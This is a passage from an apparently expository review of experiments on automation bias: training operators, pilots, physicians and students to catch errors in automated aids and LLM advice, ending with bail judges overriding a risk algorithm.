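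Hindsight makes the important signal look more obvious than it was. In San Francisco, the change to HOLD came during a busy part of the approach, soon after the monitoring pilot had probably been attending to the flaps. Judging people by standards set before the accident partly protects against this bias. The 500-foot rule was already in place, and watching television in a test car would have been wrong even without a crash. Criticism of the Ethiopian pilots deserves more caution because it depends on what a crew could reasonably work out in six minutes of alarms.

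All four cases come from transport, where governments have permanent investigators and vehicles carry recorders. A wrongly rejected job application is rarely investigated, and the applicant may never learn that software was involved. Some failures outside transport are investigated, such as Robodebt, which was the subject of a public inquiry. Transport cases also overrepresent decisions made in seconds. The Uber case's lesson about checking whether operators are paying attention probably applies to people who review job applications, but the lessons about reaction time mostly do not.

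## Experiments on training operators of automated systems

An experimenter can train two similar groups of operators differently, put both through the same failure and count how many operators in each group catch it. Simulators make this practical because they record every button press and nobody gets hurt when a trainee misses an alarm.

### Meeting a failure in training

A seeded failure is a known error that a trainer puts into training or live work to see whether the operator catches it. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested whether experiencing such failures in training protects people better than a warning does.

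The researchers recruited 24 engineering students to supervise the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft, and later excluded one who did not follow the instructions. The system kept oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within limits by itself. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, an automated aid normally raised an alarm, named the fault and listed the steps for repairing it. The students could check the aid against tank levels, flow rates and a graph of the last four minutes. Each reading appeared only after a mouse click and vanished after ten seconds, so the researchers could see which readings each student checked. The students also had to record one reading every minute and click on a symbol whenever it appeared, so checking the aid competed with other work.

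All the students spent a first session learning to find and repair faults by hand, so a lack of basic skill is unlikely to explain the later results. On another day they learned to use the aid, and the researchers warned them that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. During an hour of practice, the aid caught all ten faults for half of the students. For the other half it raised no alarm for two of the ten, and the experimenter told these students which faults they had detected.

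In the 100-minute test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Eight of the ten students who had only heard the warning (80%) failed to notice before the system reached an extreme state, compared with two of the eleven who had experienced missed alarms during practice (18%). Earlier in the test, in the two minutes before each fault, when everything looked normal, the experienced group made about 19 checks a minute and the warned group about 14.

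The aid missed another alarm three faults later. 22% of the warned group and 18% of the experienced group failed to notice, so the difference had nearly disappeared. The warned group had apparently learned from one failure during the test what the experienced group had learned in practice. Almost all the benefit of the training therefore came at the first failure. That early advantage matters more in a chemical plant than in a simulator, because the first missed alarm in a plant may kill someone.

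The same training had no measurable effect on how students handled wrong diagnoses. For the last fault of the test, the aid raised the alarm but named the wrong cause, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with little difference between the two groups. Students who had experienced missed alarms in training had learned to keep looking for faults when the aid raised no alarm, but they trusted its diagnoses as much as the other students did.

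The experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate benefit. If nine of twelve students in one group had followed the wrong diagnosis, at most three in a group of eleven could have done so for the difference to be statistically significant, meaning larger than chance would often produce. The test also included only one wrong diagnosis, at the end.

### Different failures teach different lessons

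In a companion study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, the aid gave trainees false diagnoses instead of missing alarms. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) summarise both experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* and report that people who had never seen the aid fail were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without proper checks. The training again had a narrow effect. According to a 2006 paper by the same team, which Bahner and colleagues discuss, trainees who had experienced false diagnoses checked diagnoses more thoroughly but monitored the system no more than others did while the aid was reporting no fault.

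People evidently learn to distrust one function of a machine without extending that distrust to its others. This is sensible, since a system with unreliable diagnoses may have an excellent alarm, but it means more work for trainers. An operator of the delivery vehicle who has practised with the software failing to detect a pedestrian has not thereby learned to question the software's stated reason for a stop. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every automated function.

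It is less clear whether encountering false diagnoses in training stops people from acting on one later. Only 21% of participants in the companion study, or about five out of 24, followed a wrong diagnosis. If the groups were equal in size, the difference between them would have been statistically significant only if all five people were in the same group. Two experiments with the same kind of simulation produced rates of 21% and 74%, which is a reason not to treat either number as a general error rate.

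More checking would have helped most of the students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis in the missed-alarm experiment. When the aid diagnosed earlier faults, these students had looked at 49% of the relevant readings, while those who caught the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89%. But about a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had called up every reading needed to disprove it.

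Manzey and colleagues distinguish two explanations for that last group. Some people notice that a reading contradicts the aid but decide to believe the aid anyway, while others look at the reading without taking it in. A checklist would not help either of them, because they had already done the checks it would list. Having trainees state which reading would disprove the diagnosis before they look might help more, though none of these experiments tried that.

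### What warnings and instructions can do

Telling people about the problem would take less effort than putting failures into a simulator, if it worked. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes experiments that tested this with students on a simplified flight task. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered a red zone. An automated aid announced these events and recommended a response.

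In one experiment, 80 students worked either with or without an aid that announced events. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 of 100 compared with about 84, so training that made them ignore it would have lowered their overall score.

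The students with the aid underestimated it, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. They also knew that the gauges and the map were always right. Even so, when the aid recommended something that these instruments contradicted, they followed the aid nearly two times in three. Low trust in the aid, as measured by a questionnaire, did not reliably lead them to check it.

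Another experiment compared three kinds of instruction, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. One group learned that they could check the aid's recommendations against the instruments. A second group learned that they must check them. The third group also heard that people tend to rely too much on such aids, and learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Each student or pair had six opportunities to make each kind of error.

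| Instruction | Wrong recommendations followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid | 3.31 |
| You must check it, and these are the errors people make | 2.59 |

Explaining the errors cut commission errors by about a third compared with the usual instructions. Adding the word "Verify" to every message on the screen had no detectable effect. Adding a second crew member had none either, a result Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also report in their published account of the experiment. Two people at one screen may therefore not provide independent checks, although the second person in this experiment also had multiplication problems to solve.

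None of the instructions reduced omission errors. In Bahner's experiment, by contrast, practice with missed alarms reduced omission errors but not commission errors. A plausible explanation is that a wrong recommendation appears at a definite moment and can remind people of a rule such as "check before you act", while a missing alarm gives no such reminder. People notice a missing alarm only if they are already monitoring for problems, a habit that probably takes practice to form.

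The two experiments differ in too many ways to prove this. Both groups in Bahner's experiment had been told to cross-check, while nobody in Skitka's practised with failures that the instructor pointed out afterwards. A single experiment comparing explanation, practice and both together would be a much better test.

### Can training prevent automation bias?

In their widely cited review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) conclude that automation bias affects both novices and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They also conclude that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

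The experiments support the claim that training cannot prevent operators' errors, if "prevent" means "eliminate". The best-instructed students in Skitka's experiment still followed 43% of the wrong recommendations, and two of the eleven students who had practised with missed alarms still overlooked the next one. A company should not tell a regulator that training ensures its operators will catch the system's errors.

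Training does have an effect. Manzey helped to run both of the experiments in which practice with failures changed how people checked the aid, and the fall from 80% to 18% at the first missed alarm is large. The review's sentence is accurate in that training does not prevent the problem, but readers could easily take it to mean that training does not reduce the problem either.

Ordinary practice with an automated system may make operators more complacent. Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 non-pilots 30 or 60 minutes of training with an automated flight simulation, and complacency increased when the automation was highly and constantly reliable. A long course with a system that never fails trains people to trust it. In another experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that failures change how people use an aid more strongly than good experience does, so a trainer may not need to include many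 failures.

Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency mainly by attention. It appears when other tasks compete with the automated one, as they did in Bahner's and Skitka's simulations. If they are right, an employer could reduce complacency in a way no course can by removing some of those tasks. But having time to look is not always enough, as some students called up the right readings and still ordered the wrong repair.

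### Teaching pilots what the modes do

Operators who look in the right place still need to understand what they see. *The VNAV Tutor* (Chappell, Crowther and colleagues, 1997) describes a computer-based course on vertical navigation, the function that controls an airliner's climb and descent along a programmed path. Pilots often say that this function surprises them. The course taught the function's modes and how they interact with the panel on which pilots select settings such as altitude. In an evaluation with pilots moving to highly automated aircraft, the course improved their understanding and use of the function.

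The improvement in use matters more because Sarter and Woods had found that some pilots could describe the modes but did not apply that knowledge in flight. The course covered one troublesome function, so its success is only weak evidence that a general lesson on automation would work as well.

Well over a decade later, pilots still found vertical navigation hard to explain. For *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave airline pilots a questionnaire about events in which correctly working automation did something unexpected, and analysed 178 replies. In one scenario, an aircraft is starting to level off at its assigned altitude when the controller assigns a lower one. The pilot enters the new altitude, but the aircraft keeps climbing because the autopilot has entered a mode for capturing the first altitude and no longer responds to the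 new setting.

| What surprised the pilot | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
|---|---|
| The aircraft flew through the course to the runway and turned back to it | 83% |
| The aircraft kept climbing after the pilot set a lower altitude | 49% |
| The aircraft did not turn just after take-off | 48% |
| The aircraft did not join the approach to a new runway | 29% |
| The aircraft missed an altitude restriction in a programmed descent | 21% |

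The scenario that most pilots could explain has a close equivalent in manual flying, where a pilot who approaches the runway course too fast and at too sharp an angle will also overshoot it. The two hardest scenarios depend on calculations inside the flight computer that pilots cannot see. Fewer than one pilot in twenty said they knew only a little about aircraft automation, so many were unaware of the gaps in their knowledge.

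The quality of pilots' explanations was unrelated to their experience or to where they had learned about automation. Captains did no better than first officers, although captains averaged 9,435 hours in automated aircraft and first officers 2,080. Pilots who regarded the flight computer as predictable gave better explanations, but understanding the computer probably makes it seem predictable, so this result does not show that trainers should persuade pilots that it is. The pilots were surveyed only once and were not assigned to different kinds of training.

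The finding that thousands of flying hours brought no benefit still matters for training. Ordinary work with a system shows people what it usually does, but gives them little reason to find out why. Mauro and colleagues recommend teaching four things about each mode: what it controls, which data it uses, what target it is set to reach, and what it will do when it reaches the target or fails to. An operator of the delivery vehicle could learn the same four things about each state. Learning these requires no engineering knowledge, which is consistent with Kieras and Bovair's results.

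### Practising without knowing what is coming

Pilots usually know roughly which failures a training session will contain, because instructors have a limited stock of scenarios and the refresher course becomes predictable after a few years. A pilot may then learn to carry out the correct procedure without learning to recognise when it applies.

Van Leeuwen (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Simulating Active Problem Solving in Pilot Training*, tested an alternative with 20 private pilots with little autopilot experience. They flew a moving simulator of a light aircraft with a modern digital cockpit, and practised with failures that made the autopilot behave unexpectedly. Ten pilots had to work out each problem for themselves, while the other ten practised the same scenarios but knew beforehand what would happen. Afterwards, both groups faced some failures from the training and some new ones.

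The results suggested the trade-off Van Leeuwen expected. Pilots who had trained without knowing what was coming responded somewhat faster to the new failures and kept more of the automation working for longer, while those who had known did somewhat better when the familiar failures returned. The differences were about half a standard deviation, usually considered a medium effect, but none was statistically significant.

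With ten people in each group, the experiment had less than a 20% chance of detecting a true effect of half a standard deviation using a standard two-sided test. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 64 people in each group. The result is compatible with either a useful benefit or no benefit.

If the trade-off is real, the better method depends on the type of failure. Rehearsing a known response makes sense for an emergency that engineers can foresee and that leaves only seconds to act, such as the runaway tail movement on the 737 MAX. Unpredictable practice suits systems with too many possible failures to rehearse, which includes most software that has learned from data. Many operators will need both, and the familiar drills probably come first, because a trainee who does not know the controls cannot learn much from an unfamiliar failure.

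### Which skills fade

Some of the skills Bainbridge expected operators to lose last much better than others. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even when they said they rarely practised.

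The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without a moving map, some lost track of where the aircraft was or which navigational step came next, and some were slow to recognise a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks. This is only an association, but it suggests that pilots may preserve these skills partly by following what the automation is doing and anticipating its next step.

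Casner's results complicate the NTSB's case for more manual flying after the Asiana crash. An hour of hand-flying with the map switched on mainly exercises the skills that Casner's pilots had kept. Practice in working out the aircraft's position, the next step and the likely fault would address the weaker skills. The pilots also knew that someone was grading them in the simulator, so they may have scanned the instruments more carefully than on an ordinary flight.

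People can have trouble with manual control even when their skills have not had years to fade. In an experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 56 engineering students managed faults in the life-support simulation either by hand or with one of three aids. One aid only diagnosed the fault, one also recommended actions, and one carried them out after the student approved. More automation improved performance while the automation worked. When students had to return to manual control, the group with the most automated aid had problems.

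These students had learned the task only recently, so the cause was probably lack of involvement more than forgetting. The equivalent exercise for a remote assistant who approves the software's plans all day would be to draw up some plans without seeing the software's proposal.

### Making people answer for the result

Skitka's participants were more likely to make errors if they felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility. Among the 39 students in that analysis, this feeling correlated with both omission errors (r = 0.44) and commission errors (r = 0.66). People might therefore check more if they expected to answer for their decisions.

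The three researchers who reported the crew experiment tested this in another study, also published in 2000. Students who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Holding students accountable for something narrower, such as response speed, did not have this benefit. Employers who score operators mainly on speed may therefore get faster responses without any extra checking.

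The effect did not carry over straightforwardly to professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and told some of them they would have to account for their performance. Telling them this made no significant difference, but pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

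One explanation is that airline pilots are already accountable for their flying, so an experimenter's instruction adds little. Careful people may also both feel more responsible and check more, in which case making a careless pilot feel more responsible would not lead them to check more. The researchers found the link only when they examined the data afterwards, so it merits further study but is a weak basis for a training programme.

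Mosier and colleagues also found that when pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they tended to "remember" signs they would have expected to see but that had not been there. An instructor who relies on the trainee's account in a debriefing may therefore praise a check that never took place. A recording of the screen and the controls lets them both see what was available at the time. The written reasons that operators give after an incident are prone to the same error, even when the operators are honest.

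### Rare failures and long intervals

Failures in these experiments were far more common than in most real jobs. The students in Bahner's experiment encountered three failures in a 100-minute test. At that rate, a remote assistant would encounter about 16 in a nine-hour shift. In Skitka's first experiment, the aid went wrong about once every six minutes. Such frequent errors remind people to check, so the experiments may underestimate complacency in a job where months pass without an error.

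The experiments also leave open how long the benefit of training lasts. Bahner's test took place in the same session as the training. Checking did not fall measurably over the first nine faults, but those took only about an hour. A control-room operator might have to keep up the habit for a year without a fault, and Singh and colleagues' finding about constant reliability gives some reason to expect that it would weaken. If it does, a failure exercise every few months would be worth more than a longer initial course.

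Researchers use frequent failures because studying rare ones takes many operators and a long time. Suppose the system fails to raise a needed alarm once a year for each operator, and a new course lowers the share of operators who overlook the problem from 30% to 20%. An experiment would need about 290 operators in each group, followed for a year, to have a good chance of detecting the improvement. Few employers have about 580 operators, and fewer would give half of them the training they expect to be worse.

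Using students makes smaller experiments affordable, but it is hard to predict how well the results will transfer to professionals. Students have no licence to lose and no passengers on board, so they may be less careful. They also lack years of experience with a system that nearly always works. The review by Parasuraman and Manzey supports the view that experts share the basic weakness, but professionals may not gain as much as students from two missed alarms in a practice session. An employer could test this by introducing the same failure into experienced operators' work some months after training and comparing those who had met it before with those who had not.

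## Experiments on training people to check AI advice

The aids in the simulator experiments raised alarms and named faults, but a chatbot also explains its answer, so a wrong diagnosis can come with a persuasive argument. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested how well doctors trained to use AI cope with such errors. The 44 physicians, from medical institutions in Pakistan, had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

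Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual references. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. The group with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average and the other group scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

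If the groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each of the other three. NEJM Clinician, a publication for practising doctors, reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among those who read the wrong advice.

Trained doctors still lost 14 points, so they remain vulnerable, but the trial can't show whether the course helped because every participant had taken it. Untrained doctors might have lost the same amount or more.

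Two other medical studies have the same limitation. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 trained physicians scored 71.4% with access to a language model and 42.6% without it. The result is presented as evidence of the need for AI education, but all the physicians were trained and only their access to the model varied. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could use it, so they evidently did not use much of its correct advice.

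Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 medical students a lecture on AI's limits and then a case to diagnose before and after consulting a chatbot. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so a high rating did not show whether the AI had helped. The lecture's effect is unknown because all the students were meant to hear it.

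### Wrong information from any source

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any wrong information would have the effect Qazi and colleagues found. A doctor given another patient's blood results will also make a worse diagnosis, and nobody would call that automation bias. The objection is sound, because no group in the trial received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial comparison between AI and human advice. Participants answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with an adviser and then answered again. In one experiment, participants followed a language model 83% of the time and a human adviser 65% of the time. They relied heavily on both, but more on the model. This need not mean that people defer to machines, since the model may have argued better.

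If the objection is right and doctors accept plausible errors from anyone, a course that has them practice comparing advice with the patient's notes would probably help more than a lecture on how language models work.

The trial also compared wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) included a group that received no explanations. Misleading AI explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy among the 111 medical students, so bad advice can be worse than none, at least for novices. Correct explanations brought no significant improvement.

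### Warnings shown during the task

In a follow-up trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the harm with warning signals. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes how 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating for each recommendation, shown with a traffic-light color from green to red. Each rating was the average of ratings by three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

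This study tested decision support, because the traffic-light signals were on the screen while the physicians worked. All the physicians had received AI training, and the study did not test how they performed once the signals were removed. A doctor who moves to a hospital without the signals may be no better at spotting errors than before.

The signals may also work less well on errors that models make naturally. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the three rating models were not especially likely to share them. One strong model's real mistakes are more likely to look right to another, since language models' errors tend to overlap.

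A warning can reduce the acceptance of wrong advice by making people reject more advice overall. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) randomly assigned 400 people to different kinds of help with logic questions and numerical estimates, including a disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain passages in a language model's advice. This help made people less likely to over-rely on the model, but generally did not make them better at choosing when to rely on it.

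*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern with more detailed displays of AI advice. The AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode about 28% of its correct advice and 39% of its incorrect advice. The displays changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told correct advice from incorrect advice.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with brief explanations, on questions where the model had low confidence. Human accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on questions it got wrong.

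### General lessons about AI

A short lesson can have the same side effect as a warning. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian school students to read one of two texts. One was a brief introduction to ChatGPT. The other was longer, taking about four minutes to read, and also explained how the model works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. All the students then worked on eight maths puzzles with advice from GPT-4o, which was wrong on four.

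Students who had read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong advice, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. They rejected 37% of the right advice, compared with 19%, a statistically significant difference. Overall, they correctly accepted or rejected advice 57% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the other group. If the same rates held for an AI that was right nine times in ten, those who had read the longer text would be correct 62% of the time and the other group 77%.

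The experiment was too small to rule out that the lesson usefully reduced how often students accepted wrong advice. Detecting a true difference of the size observed would take about 250 students in each group. But the experiment illustrates the danger of judging a lesson only by how many errors people catch.

It also shows that students who reject wrong advice often fail to find the right answer. The two groups together rejected wrong advice 69 times and then found the right answer only 22 times (32%), not much better than the 25% expected from picking one of the four remaining options at random. Checking ChatGPT's advice also takes maths that a lesson about ChatGPT does not teach.

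Two earlier experiments described by Puppart and Aru had more encouraging results. In Chiang and Yin (2021), a short text warning that an AI performs worse on data unlike its training data significantly reduced over-reliance. In Morrill and Noetel (2023), a five-minute text reduced both the acceptance of wrong advice and the rejection of right advice. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated systems in earlier studies. Their own study had 36 students, so the difference in results could also be due to chance.

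Longer teaching with practical exercises may work better. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop with 116 French pupils, most of them using GPT-4o mini. Pupils learned why language models make mistakes, then practised judging prompts and answers on tasks unrelated to the later test. Two days later, they solved six science problems, each with a suggested prompt. Half of these prompts left out information the AI needed.

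Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for the others. They also accepted slightly fewer good prompts, 74.4% against 79.2%, but this difference was not significant. When they used a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They judged the AI's answers more accurately and got modestly higher final scores.

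This is promising, though accepting a prompt is different from accepting wrong advice. The school also assigned whole classes by timetable rather than at random, so the classes may have already differed. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, so those who took it could have been keener.

How well informed people feel is a poor substitute for such measures. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a language model being trained rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 in a control group. That result doesn't show whether they would catch more errors. Puppart and Aru's students felt that the longer text had taught them to use ChatGPT wisely, but they then rejected more of its correct answers. Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' questionnaire scores did not reliably predict what they did.

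### Lessons about one system's failures

A more specific kind of training shows people the cases where a particular AI fails. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) tested this with 150 online workers who answered questions about short passages. The simulated AI was always right on some topics, such as music or politics, and always wrong on others.

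One group of 50 workers completed nine teaching examples. After answering each question, they saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. They then compared two related examples and wrote down a rule about when to use the AI. Another 50 workers had no lessons but, unlike the taught group, could see the AI's answer during the test before deciding whether to use it.

The two groups scored almost the same overall, 58.2 and 57.6 on a scale of 0 to 100 that measures how closely an answer matches the correct one. Taught workers scored ten points higher than untaught workers when they answered for themselves, but seven points lower when they handed a question to the AI, because they used it more often when it was wrong. They could not see the AI's answer, which may explain some of this. On topics that the lessons had not covered, they did no better overall than the untaught group, though few test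 questions were on those topics.

Only 25 of the 50 workers who were taught wrote accurate lessons. Many of the others wrote lessons that were too broad, for example that the AI was good at questions about people. Workers with accurate lessons scored about nine points higher than those without, but this may be because more capable workers both write better lessons and answer more questions correctly.

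In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) therefore had software write the rules. They first recorded how people answered alone and when they chose to use the AI. An algorithm then looked for groups of similar cases in which people used the AI too much or too little. A language model described each group in words, such as quiet highways at night, and refined the description using examples that the description had wrongly included or left out.

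Participants tried an example from each group and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then read the description and the advice to use or ignore the AI, and could browse more examples. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong. The tasks were spotting traffic lights in blurred road pictures with help from Faster R-CNN, an image-recognition model, and answering exam questions with help from GPT-3.5-turbo.

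| Who answered, and with what help | Traffic lights correct | Exam questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after the lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI and live recommendations to use or ignore it | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI, after the lessons, with live recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

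The lessons significantly improved accuracy on traffic lights, by 5.4 points, but made no difference on exam questions. People and the image model were about equally accurate, so it was useful to know when to trust the model and when to trust oneself. GPT-3.5-turbo was 20 points better than people at the exam questions, so there were fewer occasions to overrule it. Its explanations also sometimes expressed uncertainty, so people could recognise some doubtful answers without a lesson.

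The study reports total accuracy, but not how often people accepted wrong advice or rejected correct advice. On traffic lights, people who had taken the lessons chose the AI's answer in 25.5% of cases, up from 16.5%. Part of the gain in accuracy therefore probably came from accepting more correct advice, which a course that teaches only suspicion would not achieve.

Participants who got practice and feedback without the written descriptions scored 80.4% on traffic lights, not significantly more than those who had no lessons. The descriptions may therefore help, but the gap between 80.4% and the 82.6% scored with them could be due to chance, and the two versions also used different methods to choose examples.

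### Practice at finding errors

Seeing an AI fail can also make people trust it too little. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from BERT, an early language model, adapted for this task. Of these, 177 first practised on eight reviews. They decided whether the AI was right and corrected the words it had highlighted as evidence, then received feedback. The other 57 saw the same reviews as ordinary tasks, without feedback.

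People's accuracy fell from 67% before the practice to 63% after it. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they rejected its advice 70% of the time, up from 62%. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they followed its advice 39% of the time, up from 36%. There was no sign that the practice helped. However, these changes did not differ significantly from those in the group without practice, so tiredness or a harder second set of reviews may partly explain them.

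The mix of practice examples may have contributed. About half of the AI's advice was wrong during the practice, but only 20% was wrong in the test. Both before and after the practice, participants thought the AI was right about 60% of the time, when it was right 80% of the time. Trainers can include extra failures so that people learn to recognise them, but should also tell people how often the AI fails in real work.

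A hotel review also offers little to check the advice against. The students who benefited from missed alarms in Bahner's simulator could look at tank levels and flow rates. Practice at finding errors probably works best when trainees have a reliable way to find them.

People appear to need feedback on the correct answer to learn whether to trust an adviser. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, some participants had an adviser that always argued for the right answer, and others had one that always argued for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful adviser 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, they followed the helpful adviser 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. Months of work with a chatbot may therefore teach people little about its reliability if nobody tells them which answers were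 wrong.

Even with feedback, people learned how much to trust the adviser overall but not which of its answers to trust. In the first experiment, GPT-4.5 advised participants on a final question they were unsure about. It persuaded 82% of them when it argued for a false answer and 76% when it argued for a true one. An adviser that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61%.

### General lessons or specific ones

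General lessons about AI apply to many systems and do not go out of date with every update. Their results so far are mixed, and they risk making people more suspicious without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Lessons about one system's failures have clearly improved accuracy, but only on one of two tasks. They also require records of where the AI and its users go wrong, and an update can make the lessons misleading. A hospital that uses the same AI to read scans for years could justify the work of preparing such lessons more easily than an office whose chatbot changes every few months.

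None of these experiments used the same task to compare a general lesson with a lesson on the system's known failures. A fair comparison would randomly assign people to one lesson, the other or neither, and give everyone the same mixture of right and wrong advice.

Training may also help less with newer models. Xu and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini with people recruited online on questions from eight sources, including science, long documents and detecting deception. The AI was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect judgement about when to overrule the model could not have gained more than that. Experts would probably find more of its errors, but a strong model's remaining errors may also be harder to spot.

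*Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (Xiong, 2026) describes a larger trial with a more recent model, qwen3.5-plus. The trial randomly assigned 24 classes, with 480 students at three Chinese vocational colleges, to use the model, learn a five-step procedure for making decisions, do both or do neither. The procedure included reviewing the evidence and comparing alternatives, and its prompts were gradually removed over four weekly lessons. Students who had used the AI later judged ten pieces of advice without the prompts. Some of the advice was right, and some contained factual errors or ignored a constraint.

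This design tests whether people keep a skill after the support is removed, which the traffic-light trial with doctors did not test. However, Xiong registered the trial only after it had ended. In the classes that had only the AI, 17 of 120 students missed the advice test, compared with 6 of 120 in the classes that had also learned the procedure. This difference could bias the comparison. The registry entry contains no results.

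## What happens at work: override records and operators' accounts

Evidence from real work is harder to interpret than evidence from experiments because often nobody knows which advice was wrong, whereas researchers running an experiment put the errors there themselves. For example, a bail judge who jails a defendant against an algorithm's advice never finds out whether that person would have come back to court. But workplace evidence covers professionals who made real decisions over months or years.

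### Bail judges and an algorithm

A bail judge in the United States decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 of these judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm there adds up points for facts such as age at first arrest and earlier convictions. It recommends jail for defendants with the highest score for the risk of a new arrest, about 16% of cases.

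Judges may overrule the algorithm for any reason. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, they did so 18% of the time. They released 54% of the people the algorithm recommended jailing, and jailed 12% of those it recommended releasing.

Bail judges in this city may legally consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before trial. This makes their decisions unusually easy to assess. But a judge who often overrules the algorithm may just be more lenient than its designers, which reflects preference rather than skill. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the 85% with the lowest scores had been released instead.

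The judge's record can't show what the algorithm's misconduct rate would have been, because a defendant in jail has no chance to miss court. Suppose a judge and the algorithm would each jail 20 of the same 100 defendants, but agree on only ten of them. The judge releases 80 people, of whom 12 commit misconduct (15%). The algorithm would have released 70 of the same people, nine of whom commit misconduct, plus ten whom the judge jailed. Its misconduct rate would be 11% if none of those ten committed misconduct and 24% if all of them did.

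Angelova and colleagues got around this because the court's rota assigned defendants to judges almost at random. All the judges therefore saw similar groups of defendants, and some released nearly everyone with a low score. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates for all 62 judges, then extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone below a given score, to estimate how the algorithm would have done. Without the random assignment, the data could have fit anything from 0% to 98% of the judges doing worse than the algorithm.

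An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than under the algorithm at the same release rates. Around 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random, although that figure has a wide margin of error.

### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others, and were no more experienced or likely to have a law degree. Police work was the only background that predicted performance, and former officers were about 25 points less likely to be in the better group. Luck does not explain the differences well, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too (correlation 0.64).

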